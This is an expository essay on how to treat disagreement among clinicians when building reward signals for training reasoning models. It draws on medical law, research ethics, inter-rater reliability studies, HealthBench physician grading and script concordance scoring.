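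$$1.5\,h_{\text{bleed}} > 0.5\,h_{\text{stroke}},$$

that is, when a stroke is less than three times as bad as a bleed. Two clinicians who accept both figures will choose differently if one thinks a stroke five times as bad and the other only twice as bad. Another two may agree that a stroke is four times as bad but read the evidence differently. One accepts the 1.5 points and restarts after a week. The other expects waiting to lower the risk of a bleed by 3 points, and waits.

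In each pair, one clinician votes for A and the other for B, so the votes alone can't show what they disagree about. Their written reasoning might, which is a good reason to collect it. This matters because new studies could resolve the disagreement over evidence, but they can't establish how bad a stroke is compared with a bleed for the person who has to live with it.

The UK Supreme Court considered that person's right to weigh the risks in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery had diabetes and was expecting a large baby. Her obstetrician did not mention a 9–10% risk that the baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. The obstetrician thought serious harm was very unlikely, and expected that women who knew of the risk would ask for a caesarean. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and the baby suffered severe disabilities.

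The judges held that an adult of sound mind is entitled to choose among the available treatments. The doctor must take reasonable care to make the patient aware of reasonable alternatives and of any material risk. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably attach significance to it, or if the doctor should know that this particular patient would. Percentages alone can't settle whether a risk is material. The judges cited an Australian patient who was already blind in one eye and faced a risk of blindness in the other.

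By the *Montgomery* standard, the ten clinicians' votes are incomplete. If the notes don't record what the patient fears most, each clinician has weighed strokes against bleeds by their own judgment. To meet the standard, a demonstration would have to set out the reasonable plans with their risks and ask the patient, or start from a preference already in the notes. It would fail if it applied the clinician's own weighting without saying so, even if the plan was acceptable.

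Patients have only a partial say, because doctors still decide which options are reasonable. In *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court imagined a diagnosis with ten possible treatments, each of which some responsible doctors would support. If the treating doctor judges only four of them reasonable, and a responsible body of doctors agrees, the doctor must offer all four but need not mention the other six. Doctors can therefore still disagree about which options to list, and one could tell the patient about closure while another properly leaves it out.

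### Standards from research ethics and health services

Medical researchers face a related problem when they assign treatments at random, because a doctor who thinks one treatment is better seems to wrong every patient who gets the other. Freedman (1987), in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, argued that a trial needs clinical equipoise, meaning that expert clinicians as a group have not reached a consensus, and that the doctor's own preference is the wrong test. Each side recognises that the other has evidence but still thinks itself right on balance. He contrasted clinical equipoise with theoretical equipoise, an exact balance of evidence, which the slightest new finding or even a hunch upsets.

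Demonstrations of A and B would both qualify under clinical equipoise, since each has studies and competent supporters. C probably qualifies too, given the conflicting trials of closure. D would not, because no experts support it. Freedman ruled out trials of Laetrile, a quack cancer remedy, for the same reason. He also gave no weight to preferences that don't rest on public evidence of a kind that convinces other clinicians. This is quite strict for a reasoning reward, since a trace that chose B because "in my experience these patients bleed again" would fail even though B itself qualifies.

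Freedman did not say how many dissenters it takes to break a consensus. He rejected the philosopher Arthur Schafer's idea that a patient's values can restore the balance between treatments when the doctor prefers one. Freedman argued that a patient's consent doesn't make it right to offer a treatment the doctor judges inferior for that patient. His argument is less convincing when the doctor's judgement depends on how to weigh a stroke against a bleed, which *Montgomery* largely leaves to the patient.

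John Wennberg, an American physician who spent decades comparing how often doctors in different areas performed the same operations, gave more weight to patients' preferences. He considered variation warranted when it follows differences in illness, in the evidence or in what informed patients want, and unwarranted otherwise. Effective care has benefits that clearly outweigh its harms, so nearly every eligible patient should get it. Preference-sensitive care involves at least two reasonable options with different trade-offs, and the informed patient should choose. The amount of supply-sensitive care depends on how many beds and specialists an area has.

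The decision to restart the anticoagulant is mostly preference-sensitive. Freedman's standard allows five clinicians to favour A and three to favour B, and he accepted that chance may decide which clinician a patient sees. Under Wennberg's standard, patients with the same illness and wishes should get the same plan whoever is on duty. A developer who followed Wennberg would include demonstrations in which the plan changes with the patient's preference and exclude those in which it changes only with the clinician's preference.

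### Standards from the courts

The basic English test of negligence comes from a judge's direction to the jury in *Bolam* (1957). As the High Court quotes it, a doctor is not negligent if he follows "a practice accepted as proper by a responsible body of medical men", even if other doctors disagree. Judges have since added that a court may prefer one body of opinion, but that this preference doesn't make the other side negligent. Plans A, B and C would probably all pass, and the five votes for A would not count against B. But *Bolam* sets a minimum standard for deciding when a doctor is at fault, so a plan can pass without being especially good.

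In *Bolitho* (1997), the House of Lords added that the supporting opinion must have a logical basis. The experts must have compared the risks and benefits and reached a defensible conclusion. Judges seldom reject expert opinion on this ground, and isurv's *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* describes such rejections as exceptions. In *Bolitho* itself, the judges found the defence experts' opinion logical and the doctor won (Timms Law, *Clinical Negligence*).

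Expert opinion failed the test in *Penney & Ors v East Kent Health Authority* (1999). A screener had reported Sandra Penney's cervical smear as negative, and she later developed cancer. The experts on both sides agreed that a screener should pass a slide only with "absolute confidence" that it was normal, and that this slide was not normal. Two experts for the health authority still thought that a competent screener at the time could have passed it. The trial judge found this illogical because neither could explain how a screener would have told harmless changes from precancerous ones. The Court of Appeal held that he was entitled to that conclusion.

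Of the legal tests, *Bolitho* is probably the most useful for a reasoning reward. A reviewer can apply it to a written argument by checking whether the conclusion follows from the premises the clinician accepts, without deciding which plan is best. A trace that calls the risk of another bleed negligible and then waits four weeks to avoid one would fail, although a better-argued trace for the same plan would pass.

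### Four hard cases

Suppose every clinician at one hospital restarts the drug after exactly 21 days because a former head of department did. This might be defensible under *Bolam* if the hospital's doctors count as a responsible body. It might not be under *Bolitho*, and Timms Law points to earlier cases in which following a common practice did not protect the defendant. In one, *Hucks v Cole*, a doctor did not give penicillin to a new mother with an infection that he knew could spread. Several distinguished doctors testified that they would have done the same, but the court still found him negligent. The 21-day habit is less clear-cut, because no evidence supports it but it isn't obviously dangerous, and a shared date may help staff remember to restart the drug. The plan could be kept with a reason like that attached, but the trace "we always wait three weeks" should be removed.

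A minority view that later proves right is harder to classify. In the early 1980s, when most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on acid and stress, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren argued that a bacterium causes them, a discovery that won them a Nobel Prize in 2005. A doctor who prescribed antibiotics for an ulcer on a hunch in 1980 would have been right, but Freedman's test would exclude that demonstration because the doctor had no evidence that colleagues could examine. The Court of Appeal in *Penney* likewise judged the screeners by the standards of their time, and accepted that hindsight doesn't prove negligence. A rule that protects reasonable doctors who turn out to be wrong can't consistently reward doctors who were right by luck, so it will exclude some correct answers. Developers can reduce this problem by dating each demonstration and by leaving unsupported views out of the training set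 instead of labelling them bad. R-AIRL has no such middle category between good and bad for the policy's own traces.

Financial incentives and fear of litigation are harder to detect. A clinician may expect blame for a bleed after restarting the drug, whereas a stroke during the pause may look like bad luck, so fear of a lawsuit could favour B. A hospital that earns more from closures could encourage C. Colleagues wouldn't accept either motive as a reason for this patient's treatment, but the clinician's written trace can be the same as one written without that motive. *Bolam* doesn't help, because it concerns the practice and not the motive. Wennberg's comparisons are more likely to expose the problem, since they can show that treatment varies with equipment or fees instead of illness. The law can also create such motives. The judges in *McCulloch* worried that a duty to disclose every possible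 treatment would lead doctors to list them all to protect themselves.

A doctor may choose plan A for a case this week and plan B for the same case next week. If a new trial changed the doctor's mind, the later answer should replace the earlier one. If nothing changed, the inconsistency is occasion noise, even though both plans are defensible. It may also mean the doctor finds A and B about equally good. Both traces could then be sound demonstrations, but neither choice would be much evidence of a preference.

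### Tests that an outsider could run

A developer who isn't a clinician can still do much to sort the ten votes. The simplest check is to present the case again several weeks later, with incidental details changed so that nobody recognises it. Borgohain and Mariathas make this their highest priority for future work. If the three who chose B choose it again, occasion noise is a less likely explanation for their votes, though they could be repeating a mistake.

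The developer can also ask the clinicians what else they would want to know, add those facts to the case, including the patient's priorities, and ask them to decide again. One version could describe a patient who fears a stroke most, and another a patient who was terrified by their last bleed. If nearly all ten clinicians choose A for the first patient and B for the second, the original split was largely about patient values missing from the notes. If they still split five, three and two in both versions, they probably disagree about the evidence or are ignoring the patient's priorities.

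Asking clinicians for their reasons works best before they learn what their colleagues chose. Reviewers can then check the facts, the cited evidence and the logic. The developer can test whether a stated reason drives the choice by changing the fact it depends on. For example, a clinician who waits to restart because the ulcer looks slow to heal should be willing to restart sooner if the endoscopy shows that it has healed.

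Finally, the developer can show each plan and its reasons, without names, to the clinicians who chose differently. It is better to ask them "Would this be acceptable from a competent colleague?" than "Would you do this?", which mostly measures popularity. Some of the reviewers should come from other hospitals, because people who share a habit will tend to accept it. The set should also include plan D, with the best argument anyone can write for it. If the reviewers accept D, they are being polite, and their acceptance of C means little. Neither Freedman nor the judges said how many colleagues must find a plan acceptable, so the developer has to choose a threshold, preferably before seeing the answers.

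## How often clinicians disagree, with each other and with themselves

Researchers have already run some of these tests, though mostly on diagnoses and grades and rarely on treatment choices. The results give a rough idea of how much a panel's answers vary. In a few experiments the same clinicians answered twice, so a developer can estimate how much of the variation is occasion noise.

### Correcting agreement for chance

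Two clinicians who answered at random would still agree some of the time. Kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate that chance alone would produce, given how often each clinician uses each answer, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Perfect agreement gives 1, chance agreement gives 0, and anything worse than chance is negative.

Suppose two clinicians review the same 100 patients who have had a gut bleed, decide whether to refer each one for closure of the left atrial appendage, and agree on 90 of them. If each clinician refers half the patients, chance agreement is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and kappa is (0.9 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.8. If each refers only 15 patients, chance agreement rises to 0.15² + 0.85² = 0.745, and kappa falls to 0.61. The clinicians disagree on ten patients in both cases, but kappa is lower in the second because two clinicians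 who rarely refer anyone would agree on most patients by chance.

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians judged whether language models had answered clinical questions correctly. Pairs of physicians agreed 84.1% of the time on average, but their average kappa was only 0.612. The gap between the two figures was widest for two models whose answers were judged correct 13.6% and 16.6% of the time. A kappa is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how common each judgment was.

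### Two interviews with the same patient

Psychiatrists have few laboratory tests to settle a diagnosis, so they have studied their own agreement for decades. Before the American Psychiatric Association published DSM-5, the current edition of its diagnostic manual, eleven centres in the United States and Canada tested the draft criteria. In *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013), two clinicians interviewed each patient separately, in their usual way and without knowing any earlier diagnosis. The interviews were four hours to two weeks apart, according to *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part III*.

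Of the 23 diagnoses with enough patients for a precise estimate, 14 had a kappa of at least 0.40 and three fell below 0.20. Kappa was 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) in adults but only 0.28 for major depression, one of the most common diagnoses in psychiatry.

A kappa can be turned into a more concrete figure. If a share $p$ of patients receives a diagnosis, the chance that the second clinician confirms a diagnosis made by the first is

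$$p + \kappa(1-p).$$

Clinicians at the four adult sites diagnosed major depression in about 30% of patients, so when one clinician diagnosed it, the second confirmed the diagnosis roughly 50% of the time (0.3 + 0.28 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5). The corresponding figure for PTSD is about 82%. For depression, the two clinicians agreed on about 70% of all patients, including those whom neither diagnosed. *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) quotes the depression result as agreement only 4–15% of the time. That range is far too low for overall agreement and closer to the share of all patients whom both clinicians diagnosed with depression.

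Much of this disagreement may come from missing or different information. Patients tell different things to different interviewers, and the trial's researchers note that a second interview often brings out something new. Clinicians can also disagree about how many disorders a patient has. If one diagnoses PTSD, depression, anxiety and alcohol misuse, and another thinks PTSD explains all the symptoms, they agree on PTSD but disagree on the other three diagnoses. The depression criteria had not changed since the previous edition. The manual's working group had proposed a separate category for mixed anxiety and depression, but the editorial *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5* reports that its kappa was 0.

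Agreement also varied widely between hospitals. For depression, kappa was 0.42 in Los Angeles and 0.13 in San Antonio. For bipolar I disorder, it was 0.73 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.27 in San Antonio. A developer could therefore measure very different levels of disagreement at different hospitals.

### The same slides nine months later

Pathologists who read the same slide have the same information, so their disagreements can't come from differing information, which was one of the explanations for the psychiatrists' results. Borgohain and Mariathas cite two linked experiments on breast biopsies. In the first, 115 pathologists in eight US states each read 60 slides, one per patient, and the researchers compared their 6,900 diagnoses with those of three experts. The experts had first read the slides separately, all agreeing on 75% of them, and then discussed the rest. In the second, 49 pathologists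 read the same 60 slides again at least nine months later.

| Diagnosis | Agreed with the experts (%) | Agreed with a colleague (%) | Agreed with own earlier reading (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasive cancer | 96 | 89 | 92 |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ (cancer cells confined to the milk ducts) | 84 | 79 | 84 |
| Atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer but raise the risk of it) | 48 | 43 | 53 |
| Benign without atypia | 87 | 77 | 84 |

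Overall, 75.3% of the diagnoses in the first experiment matched the experts'. The researchers deliberately included many difficult slides, so this figure understates agreement in ordinary practice. The ASCO Post's *Some Diagnostic Variability in Interpreting Breast Biopsy Slides* reports that, with results weighted to the usual mix of biopsies, the experts would confirm 92.3% of diagnoses. They would confirm only about 38% of atypia diagnoses, however, and would call most of the others benign.

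The last two columns of the table are the most useful for a developer. On atypia, pathologists disagreed with a colleague 57% of the time and with their own earlier reading 47% of the time. Two pathologists with identical training and opinions would presumably still disagree about 47% of the time because of occasion noise alone. Stable differences between pathologists, including any legitimate ones, add only the remaining ten percentage points. By this estimate, occasion noise accounts for about four fifths of the disagreement over atypia and 70% to 76% of the disagreement over the other three diagnoses.

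Radiologists looking for tuberculosis disagree with colleagues 25% of the time and with themselves 20% of the time, according to figures cited in *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2018). The rate of disagreement with oneself is again four fifths of the rate of disagreement with colleagues.

These results count against the idea that experts disagree mostly because they hold different considered views. A developer who treated each minority reading of atypia as a minority opinion would include many readings that the same pathologist would not repeat. The estimate is rough, though, because some pathologists may have learned something in nine months, and this method counts the resulting changes as noise. Reading a slide also differs from choosing a treatment, and a clinician who has argued in writing for waiting four weeks may be more likely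 to choose the same plan again.

### More recent repeat tests

Recent studies suggest that how often clinicians agree with themselves depends heavily on the task. In *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer*, pathologists learned to score a protein on tumour cells that helps doctors decide who should receive immunotherapy. They scored the same 15 samples on two different days, for 4,441 repeated readings in all. Their readings agreed 95.9% of the time on whether a sample reached 1% and 91.4% on whether it reached 50%, with kappas of 0.87 and 0.83. These pathologists had just been trained, used numerical cut-offs and may have remembered some samples, so the results probably show how consistent readers can be under good conditions.

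Radiotherapists who graded photographs of radiation-damaged skin were much less consistent. In *Reliability of radiotherapist assessment for radiation induced skin-toxicity*, individual therapists gave the same grade twice to between 45% and 88% of the images, and three of the 20 matched their own grades less than half the time. The study's labels are generous, since a match of 50% to 69% counts as good agreement and the percentages aren't corrected for chance.

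Only one of these studies had raters repeat a decision about what to do with a patient. In *Preliminary accuracy, inter- and intra-rater reliability*, five raters used a checklist to judge whether each of 40 real or simulated patients might have a torn artery in the neck, and whether to refer them. When they repeated the task, individual raters made the same referral decision for between 75% and 98% of patients, with kappas from 0.457 to 0.931. Five people are too few to show what is typical, but the range suggests that a developer should measure each clinician's consistency separately instead of assuming an average level of noise.

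There is less evidence on treatment choices that patients helped make. The scoping review *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* excluded decisions physicians shared with patients. Seven of its 14 studies documented pattern noise, according to Borgohain and Mariathas. But the review can't show how often the variation followed patients' wishes, and Wennberg would have considered such variation warranted.

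### Eleven consultants and eleven classifiers

If some clinicians consistently follow different rules, a model trained on one of them should behave differently from a model trained on another. Sylolypavan and colleagues tested this with eleven intensive-care consultants in Glasgow. Each consultant used the same 60 hourly patient records to grade how ill the patient was, from A (fairly stable) to E (severe instability of the heart and circulation). Each record contained only six numbers, covering two drugs, the oxygen supplied, the oxygen in the blood, blood pressure and heart rate.

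Fleiss' kappa, which handles more than two raters, was 0.383 across the eleven consultants on the Glasgow data. The researchers then trained a separate classifier on each consultant's grades and ran all eleven classifiers on 2,600 records from a Swiss hospital. Kappa between pairs of classifiers averaged 0.255 and ranged from −0.01 to 0.48. Agreement was lower for patients about to leave intensive care alive (0.174) than for patients about to die (0.267).

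The consultants may have followed different rules, or 60 examples may have been too few for a classifier to learn any rule well. The experiment can't separate these two explanations for the divergence. Training two classifiers on different halves of one consultant's grades would have helped, because any disagreement between them could come only from that consultant's inconsistency or the shortage of data. The consultants also didn't grade any record twice, though Sylolypavan and colleagues plan to test repeat grading.

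They did measure consistency indirectly, by training a classifier on some of each consultant's grades and checking how well it predicted the rest. The classifiers were right between 50% and 77% of the time, depending on the consultant. Two of the most predictable consultants still graded very differently. One gave the middle grade, C, to 3.3% of the records and E to 10%, while the other gave C to 36.7% and E to 1.7%. Agreement between the classifiers trained on these two consultants' grades had a kappa of only 0.27.

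Sylolypavan and colleagues suggest that such differences may be valid and clinically useful. The predictability of the two consultants' grades is reasonable evidence that they had stable habits, since random grades would be hard to predict. It is weaker evidence that both habits were defensible, because nobody asked for their reasons and a consultant can misjudge every patient in the same way. Predictability is also an imperfect test of consistency, since a classifier trained on 60 examples would have trouble predicting the grades of a consultant who reliably applied a subtle rule.

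In a method such as R-AIRL, a critic trained mostly on one clinician's cases could learn that clinician's habits, even if colleagues at the same hospital grade quite differently. The verbal labels for kappa won't help a developer judge how serious this risk is, because they differ between scales. A kappa of 0.5 is "good" on the scale in the DSM-5 trials, "weak" on the one that Sylolypavan and colleagues use for pairs of raters, and "moderate" on the one they use for larger groups.

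### Predicting which images doctors will dispute

Raghu and colleagues asked whether a model could predict disagreement between doctors from the case itself. They used photographs of the back of the eye that doctors had graded from 1 to 5 for damage caused by diabetes. A grade of 3 or higher means the patient needs to see a specialist soon. On more than 20% of the images, some doctors gave a grade of 3 or higher and others gave a lower one.

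To measure disagreement, they used the chance that two grades drawn at random from those given to an image would differ:

$$U = 1 - \sum_{l} p_l^2,$$

where $p_l$ is the share of doctors who chose grade $l$. For the ten clinicians and the anticoagulant, this gives 1 − (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²) = 0.62. The two draws may pick the same clinician. Two different clinicians from that panel choose different plans 69% of the time.

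Given a disputed and an undisputed image, their best model ranked the disputed one as more likely to cause disagreement 78.1% of the time, so disagreement depended partly on the image. If doctors had made slips at the same rate on every image, the model could have done no better than 50%. But predictable disagreement isn't necessarily legitimate. Pathologists contradict their own earlier readings most often on atypia, and a model could learn to flag those slides too.

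The model trained to predict disagreement directly did slightly better than one trained to predict the grades, with disagreement then measured from the spread of its predictions (78.1% against 76.6%). Raghu and colleagues prove that the second approach is biased when doctors have information that the model lacks. Suppose two patients have identical photographs, but one has a medical history that leads every doctor to refer and the other has a history that leads no doctor to refer. The doctors agree about each patient. A model given only the photographs will predict a 50% chance of referral and produce $U = 0.5$, the highest possible value with two options. In symbols, it calculates $U(\mathbb{E}[p])$ when the true average disagreement is $\mathbb{E}[U(p)]$, which is zero here.

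A developer could make the same mistake with clinical notes. If half the patients who bled were terrified of a stroke and half were terrified of another bleed, but clinicians didn't record which, they would appear split between restarting early and restarting late, even though every clinician might have followed the patient's wishes.

### What physicians dispute in HealthBench

Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians from HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark for health questions. In each judgement, a physician decided whether a chatbot's answer met one written criterion. The judgements covered 34 criteria and 29,511 combinations of conversation, answer and criterion. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of these combinations.

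Their main model treats each judgement $y$ as the sum of an overall average, an effect of the physician, an effect of the criterion and a remainder:

$$y = \mu + a_{\text{physician}} + c_{\text{criterion}} + e.$$

| Source | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Remainder | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The criterion matters mainly because chatbots fail some criteria more often than others, and physicians can easily agree that an answer failed a difficult one. When Borgohain and Mariathas analysed disagreement itself instead of the met or not-met marks, the criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance, depending on the model.

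The 2.4% covers only differences in how lenient physicians are overall, so it doesn't show that they are nearly interchangeable. One physician might pass every cautious answer and fail every blunt one, while another does the reverse. If half the answers were cautious and half blunt, both would pass 50% of them and the physician effect would be zero, even though the two disagreed on every answer.

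There is some evidence of stable differences like these. When Borgohain and Mariathas let each physician's strictness vary by criterion, the criterion's share of the variance fell by half and the remainder didn't change. If the missing half went to this new term, about 8% of the total variance comes from physicians applying particular criteria in their own consistent way. Together with leniency, this would make up about a sixth of the variance between physicians judging the same answer.

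Borgohain and Mariathas found little that explained the rest of the disagreement. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the rate of disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points. Of 300 comparisons between pairs of medical specialties, none was significant after correction for multiple tests. Physicians disagreed just as often on questions from their own specialty, though this test was weak because the researchers had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician graded.

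The disputes were also hard to predict. A model using simple features, such as the length of the answer, ranked a disputed case above an undisputed one 58% of the time. Models using a numerical summary of the full text did so about 48% of the time, no better than guessing. Disputes over chatbot answers are apparently much harder to predict than disputes over retinal photographs, so a developer probably can't rely on a simple filter to find the contested cases.

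Physicians rarely disagreed about clearly good answers and disagreed most about middling ones. This is partly arithmetic, because an answer that half the physicians pass is by definition disputed. After the researchers corrected for most of this effect, the pattern was weaker but still present, and it explained about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

### Missing information and medical uncertainty

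The HealthBench result most relevant to legitimate disagreement is that clinicians disagreed more when information was missing or ambiguous, but not when the uncertainty was purely medical. The disagreement rate was 28.0% with missing or ambiguous information and 13.2% with no uncertainty, an odds ratio of 2.55. For purely medical uncertainty, the odds ratio was 1.01.

In a second set of labels, physicians also disagreed more often when information was missing: on 35.3% of cases in which the question gave too little context, compared with 25.8% of cases in which it gave enough. *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports a similar pattern between two groups of physicians who made 82,500 matched decisions about whether Chinese-language medical answers met set criteria. Cases with low agreement often involved answers that were broadly plausible but left important details implicit, such as when to seek emergency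 care or which drugs to avoid. Some physicians may have given credit for what an answer implied while others wanted it spelled out. One group was mostly residents and the other mostly more senior doctors, so differences in experience may also have contributed.

Physicians disagreed about as often on questions with no settled medical answer as on other questions, with an odds ratio of 1.01 (confidence interval 0.82 to 1.25). Even the upper end of that interval would raise disagreement only from 13.2% to about 16%. If legitimate disagreement were the main reason physicians differ, one would expect them to disagree more on the unsettled questions.

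However, the comparison probably covers a narrow set of judgements. Its overall disagreement rate is 19.2%, the same rate that Borgohain and Mariathas report for the part of HealthBench about hedging. If these are the same cases, the physicians were mainly judging whether a chatbot had expressed the right amount of uncertainty. Doctors can agree on that and still choose different treatments, so the odds ratio of 1.01 is weak evidence about treatment decisions.

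The estimate of the effect of missing information has a similar weakness, because Borgohain and Mariathas don't report adjusting this comparison for the criterion. If vague questions tend to come with criteria that are harder to judge, such as whether the chatbot asked for the right missing facts, the criteria could explain part of the increase. They are unlikely to explain all of it, given the other evidence, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

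### Which studies can separate noise from legitimate disagreement

HealthBench can't show how many cases are truly contested, because 94.1% of them had exactly two graders. If physicians were evenly split on 45% of cases and unanimous on the rest, two random graders would disagree 22.5% of the time. They would disagree equally often if about 13% of physicians dissented on every case, even though none of the cases would then be a real controversy. Telling these two situations apart takes more graders per case.

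No physician graded the same case twice, either, so any figure for occasion noise in HealthBench is a guess. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that it could account for 20% to 40% of the remainder, based on pathologists' poor self-agreement on atypia. If occasion noise caused four fifths of the disagreement, as it seems to for atypia, the figure would be about 60%. Neither estimate is reliable, because judging a chatbot's answer is a different task from reading a slide.

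| Study | Did everyone have the same information? | Did anyone answer twice? | What the design can separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSM-5 interviews | No | No | Very little, since each interview could produce different facts |
| Breast biopsies | Yes | Yes | Occasion noise from stable differences |
| Neck artery referrals | Yes | Yes | Occasion noise from stable differences, but with only five raters |
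| Intensive-care grades | Yes | No | Predictable graders from unpredictable ones |
| Retinal photographs | They graded the same images | No | Images that attract disagreement from images that don't |
| HealthBench | Yes | No | General leniency from everything else |

None of these studies can identify legitimate disagreement directly, because that would require clinicians to give reasons and their colleagues to say whether those reasons were acceptable. The repeat tests can only set an upper limit on how much of the disagreement is legitimate, because a difference that disappears when the same person answers again was not a settled view. For atypia, that limit is about a fifth of the disagreement, and some of that fifth will be stable error or habit.

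The limit for treatment choices is unknown, but a developer could estimate it for a particular panel. Two clinicians from the panel of ten choose different plans for the anticoagulant 69% of the time. If clinicians changed their own plans 10% of the time when they saw the case again, occasion noise would account for about a seventh of the disagreement, and most of it could reflect legitimate differences. If they changed their plans 55% of the time, occasion noise would account for about four fifths, and the developer could learn very little from most of the split between A, B and C about what any of the ten clinicians believed.

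## Script concordance scoring: partial credit from a panel

Medical schools face a version of the developer's problem when they test students on cases the examiners disagree about. Since the late 1990s, some have used the script concordance test, whose questions have no single correct answer. A panel of experienced clinicians answers the same questions independently, and a student's answer earns credit according to how many panellists chose it. Educators call this aggregate scoring. It gives minority answers partial credit, so it looks like a natural reward for a model that learns from clinicians who disagree.

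### What the student sees

Each item begins with a short case that leaves something uncertain. The student then reads a hypothesis (a diagnosis, test or treatment a doctor might consider) and a new finding, and rates from −2 to +2 how the finding changes the hypothesis. *Script Concordance Testing* (Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues, 2013) suggests labels for the scale. For a diagnosis, −2 means "ruled out or almost ruled out", 0 means neither more nor less likely, and +2 means certain or almost certain. In one of the paper's treatment items, a woman on aspirin has had a brief episode of slurred speech and a clumsy hand. The hypothesis is to switch her to another drug, clopidogrel, and the new finding is that she once had a stomach ulcer.

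The format comes from a theory that experienced clinicians store what they know about each condition as an illness script, a network of linked knowledge about who gets it, how it looks and what to do about it. A young woman with a severe one-sided headache activates the script for migraine, which leads the doctor to expect nausea and discomfort in bright light. A fever and a stiff neck don't fit that script, and they activate the one for meningitis. Each new finding counts for a hypothesis, against it or neither way, and the test samples that judgement many times. Scores tend to rise with training, as the theory predicts. But *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores* (Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues, 2018), written by some of the same researchers, concedes that few data show the test reveals how knowledge is organised in anyone's mind.

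The test also covers only one part of clinical reasoning. It supplies the hypothesis and the finding, so the student doesn't have to think of a diagnosis or decide what to ask the patient. Neither the student nor the panel writes down any reasons. A developer who borrowed the test could use it to score only the step in a reasoning trace where a new fact changes the writer's mind.

### Scoring one item

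In an invented item about the patient with the gut bleed, the hypothesis is restarting the anticoagulant after one week, and the new finding is that the patient had a stroke two years ago. Ten panellists answer.

| Answer | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panellists who chose it | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Credit | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |

If $n_k$ panellists chose answer $k$, and $n_{\text{mode}}$ chose the most popular answer, the credit for $k$ is

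$$c_k = \frac{n_k}{n_{\text{mode}}}.$$

Most panellists think a past stroke strengthens the case for an early restart. The one who answered −1 may have considered that a past stroke also raises the risk of bleeding into the brain. A student's total is the average credit over all items, multiplied by 100.

For this patient, the same formula gives a credit of 1 to A (restarting after one week), 0.6 to B (restarting after four weeks), 0.4 to C (referral for closure) and 0 to D (the double dose). Unlike R-AIRL's log-odds, credit can't fall below zero, so the developer doesn't need a cap and C stays well above D.

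### Why educators keep the disagreement

In consensus scoring, the alternative to aggregate scoring, the panel settles on one right answer. Bernard Charlin, one of the test's inventors, and colleagues compared the two methods in 2002. Lubarsky and colleagues cite that study and one from 2006 for the finding that variation within the panel, up to a point, is a key source of the test's ability to distinguish examinees. Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008), in *Script Concordance Tests*, likewise report that questions on which panellists differ detect levels of clinical experience better than questions on which they agree. The educators' case for partial credit is therefore mostly that it improves measurement, and they have not shown that the minority answers are clinically sound.

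In *Validation of undergraduate medical student script concordance test (SCT) scores*, Goos, Schubach and colleagues (2016) applied five scoring rules to the same answers from 56 students. The questions were about sudden severe abdominal pain, and 16 surgeons had set the key. The table shows how each rule scores the invented item and how reliable it was in the 2016 study. Reliability was measured with Cronbach's alpha, which is higher when the questions in a test rank people in a similar order.

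| Scoring rule | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.75 |
| Distance from the modal answer | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Average of the two rules above | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Distance from the panel's mean (here 0.8) | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.7 | 0.79 |
| Only the modal answer counts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.68 |

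Scoring only the modal answer did worst, which supports partial credit, though the gap is modest for a sample of 56 students. It is hard to tell which of the other four rules did best. The distance rules deduct a quarter of a point for each step away from the target, so they give credit to answers that no panellist chose, such as −2 on this item, which earns up to 0.3.

Some disagreement among the panel is useful, but Fournier and colleagues treat very wide disagreement on a question as measurement error, and test writers routinely discard such questions. In published tests, up to a quarter of the original questions have been weak for this or other reasons. Discarding questions that divide the panel makes sense for an exam, because a question that splits it evenly across five answers can't be used to rank candidates. However, a developer who did the same would lose the cases on which clinicians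 differ most, including any where two groups hold stable, opposing views for good reasons. Asking the panel the same question twice would help distinguish those cases from badly written ones.

### Who sits on the panel

A 2005 study by Robert Gagnon and colleagues set the usual panel size. Exams with serious consequences need a panel of at least 15 members, and going beyond 20 adds little. Reliability drops with fewer than ten.

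Those figures are for total scores on whole tests, typically 60 to 90 questions long, where errors in the key partly cancel out. A reward acts on each case separately. Suppose the whole profession splits 50%, 30% and 20% between plans A, B and C. A random panel of ten would give B or C more votes than A about 23% of the time, and a panel of twenty about 14% of the time. The plan less popular in the profession would then get full credit, and A would get less. Training on many similar patients would average out some of these errors, as a long exam does, but a rare kind of patient might appear only once.

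Peyrony, Hutin and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of panelists' experience on script concordance test scores of medical students*, tested whether panellists' experience affects students' scores. They recruited 75 panellists: 31 residents (doctors still in specialist training), 21 physicians less than five years past residency and 23 physicians further past it. Of the 985 French medical students who took a 30-question test on cardiology and emergency medicine, 935 gave nearly complete answers, and the researchers scored these students against each group in turn.

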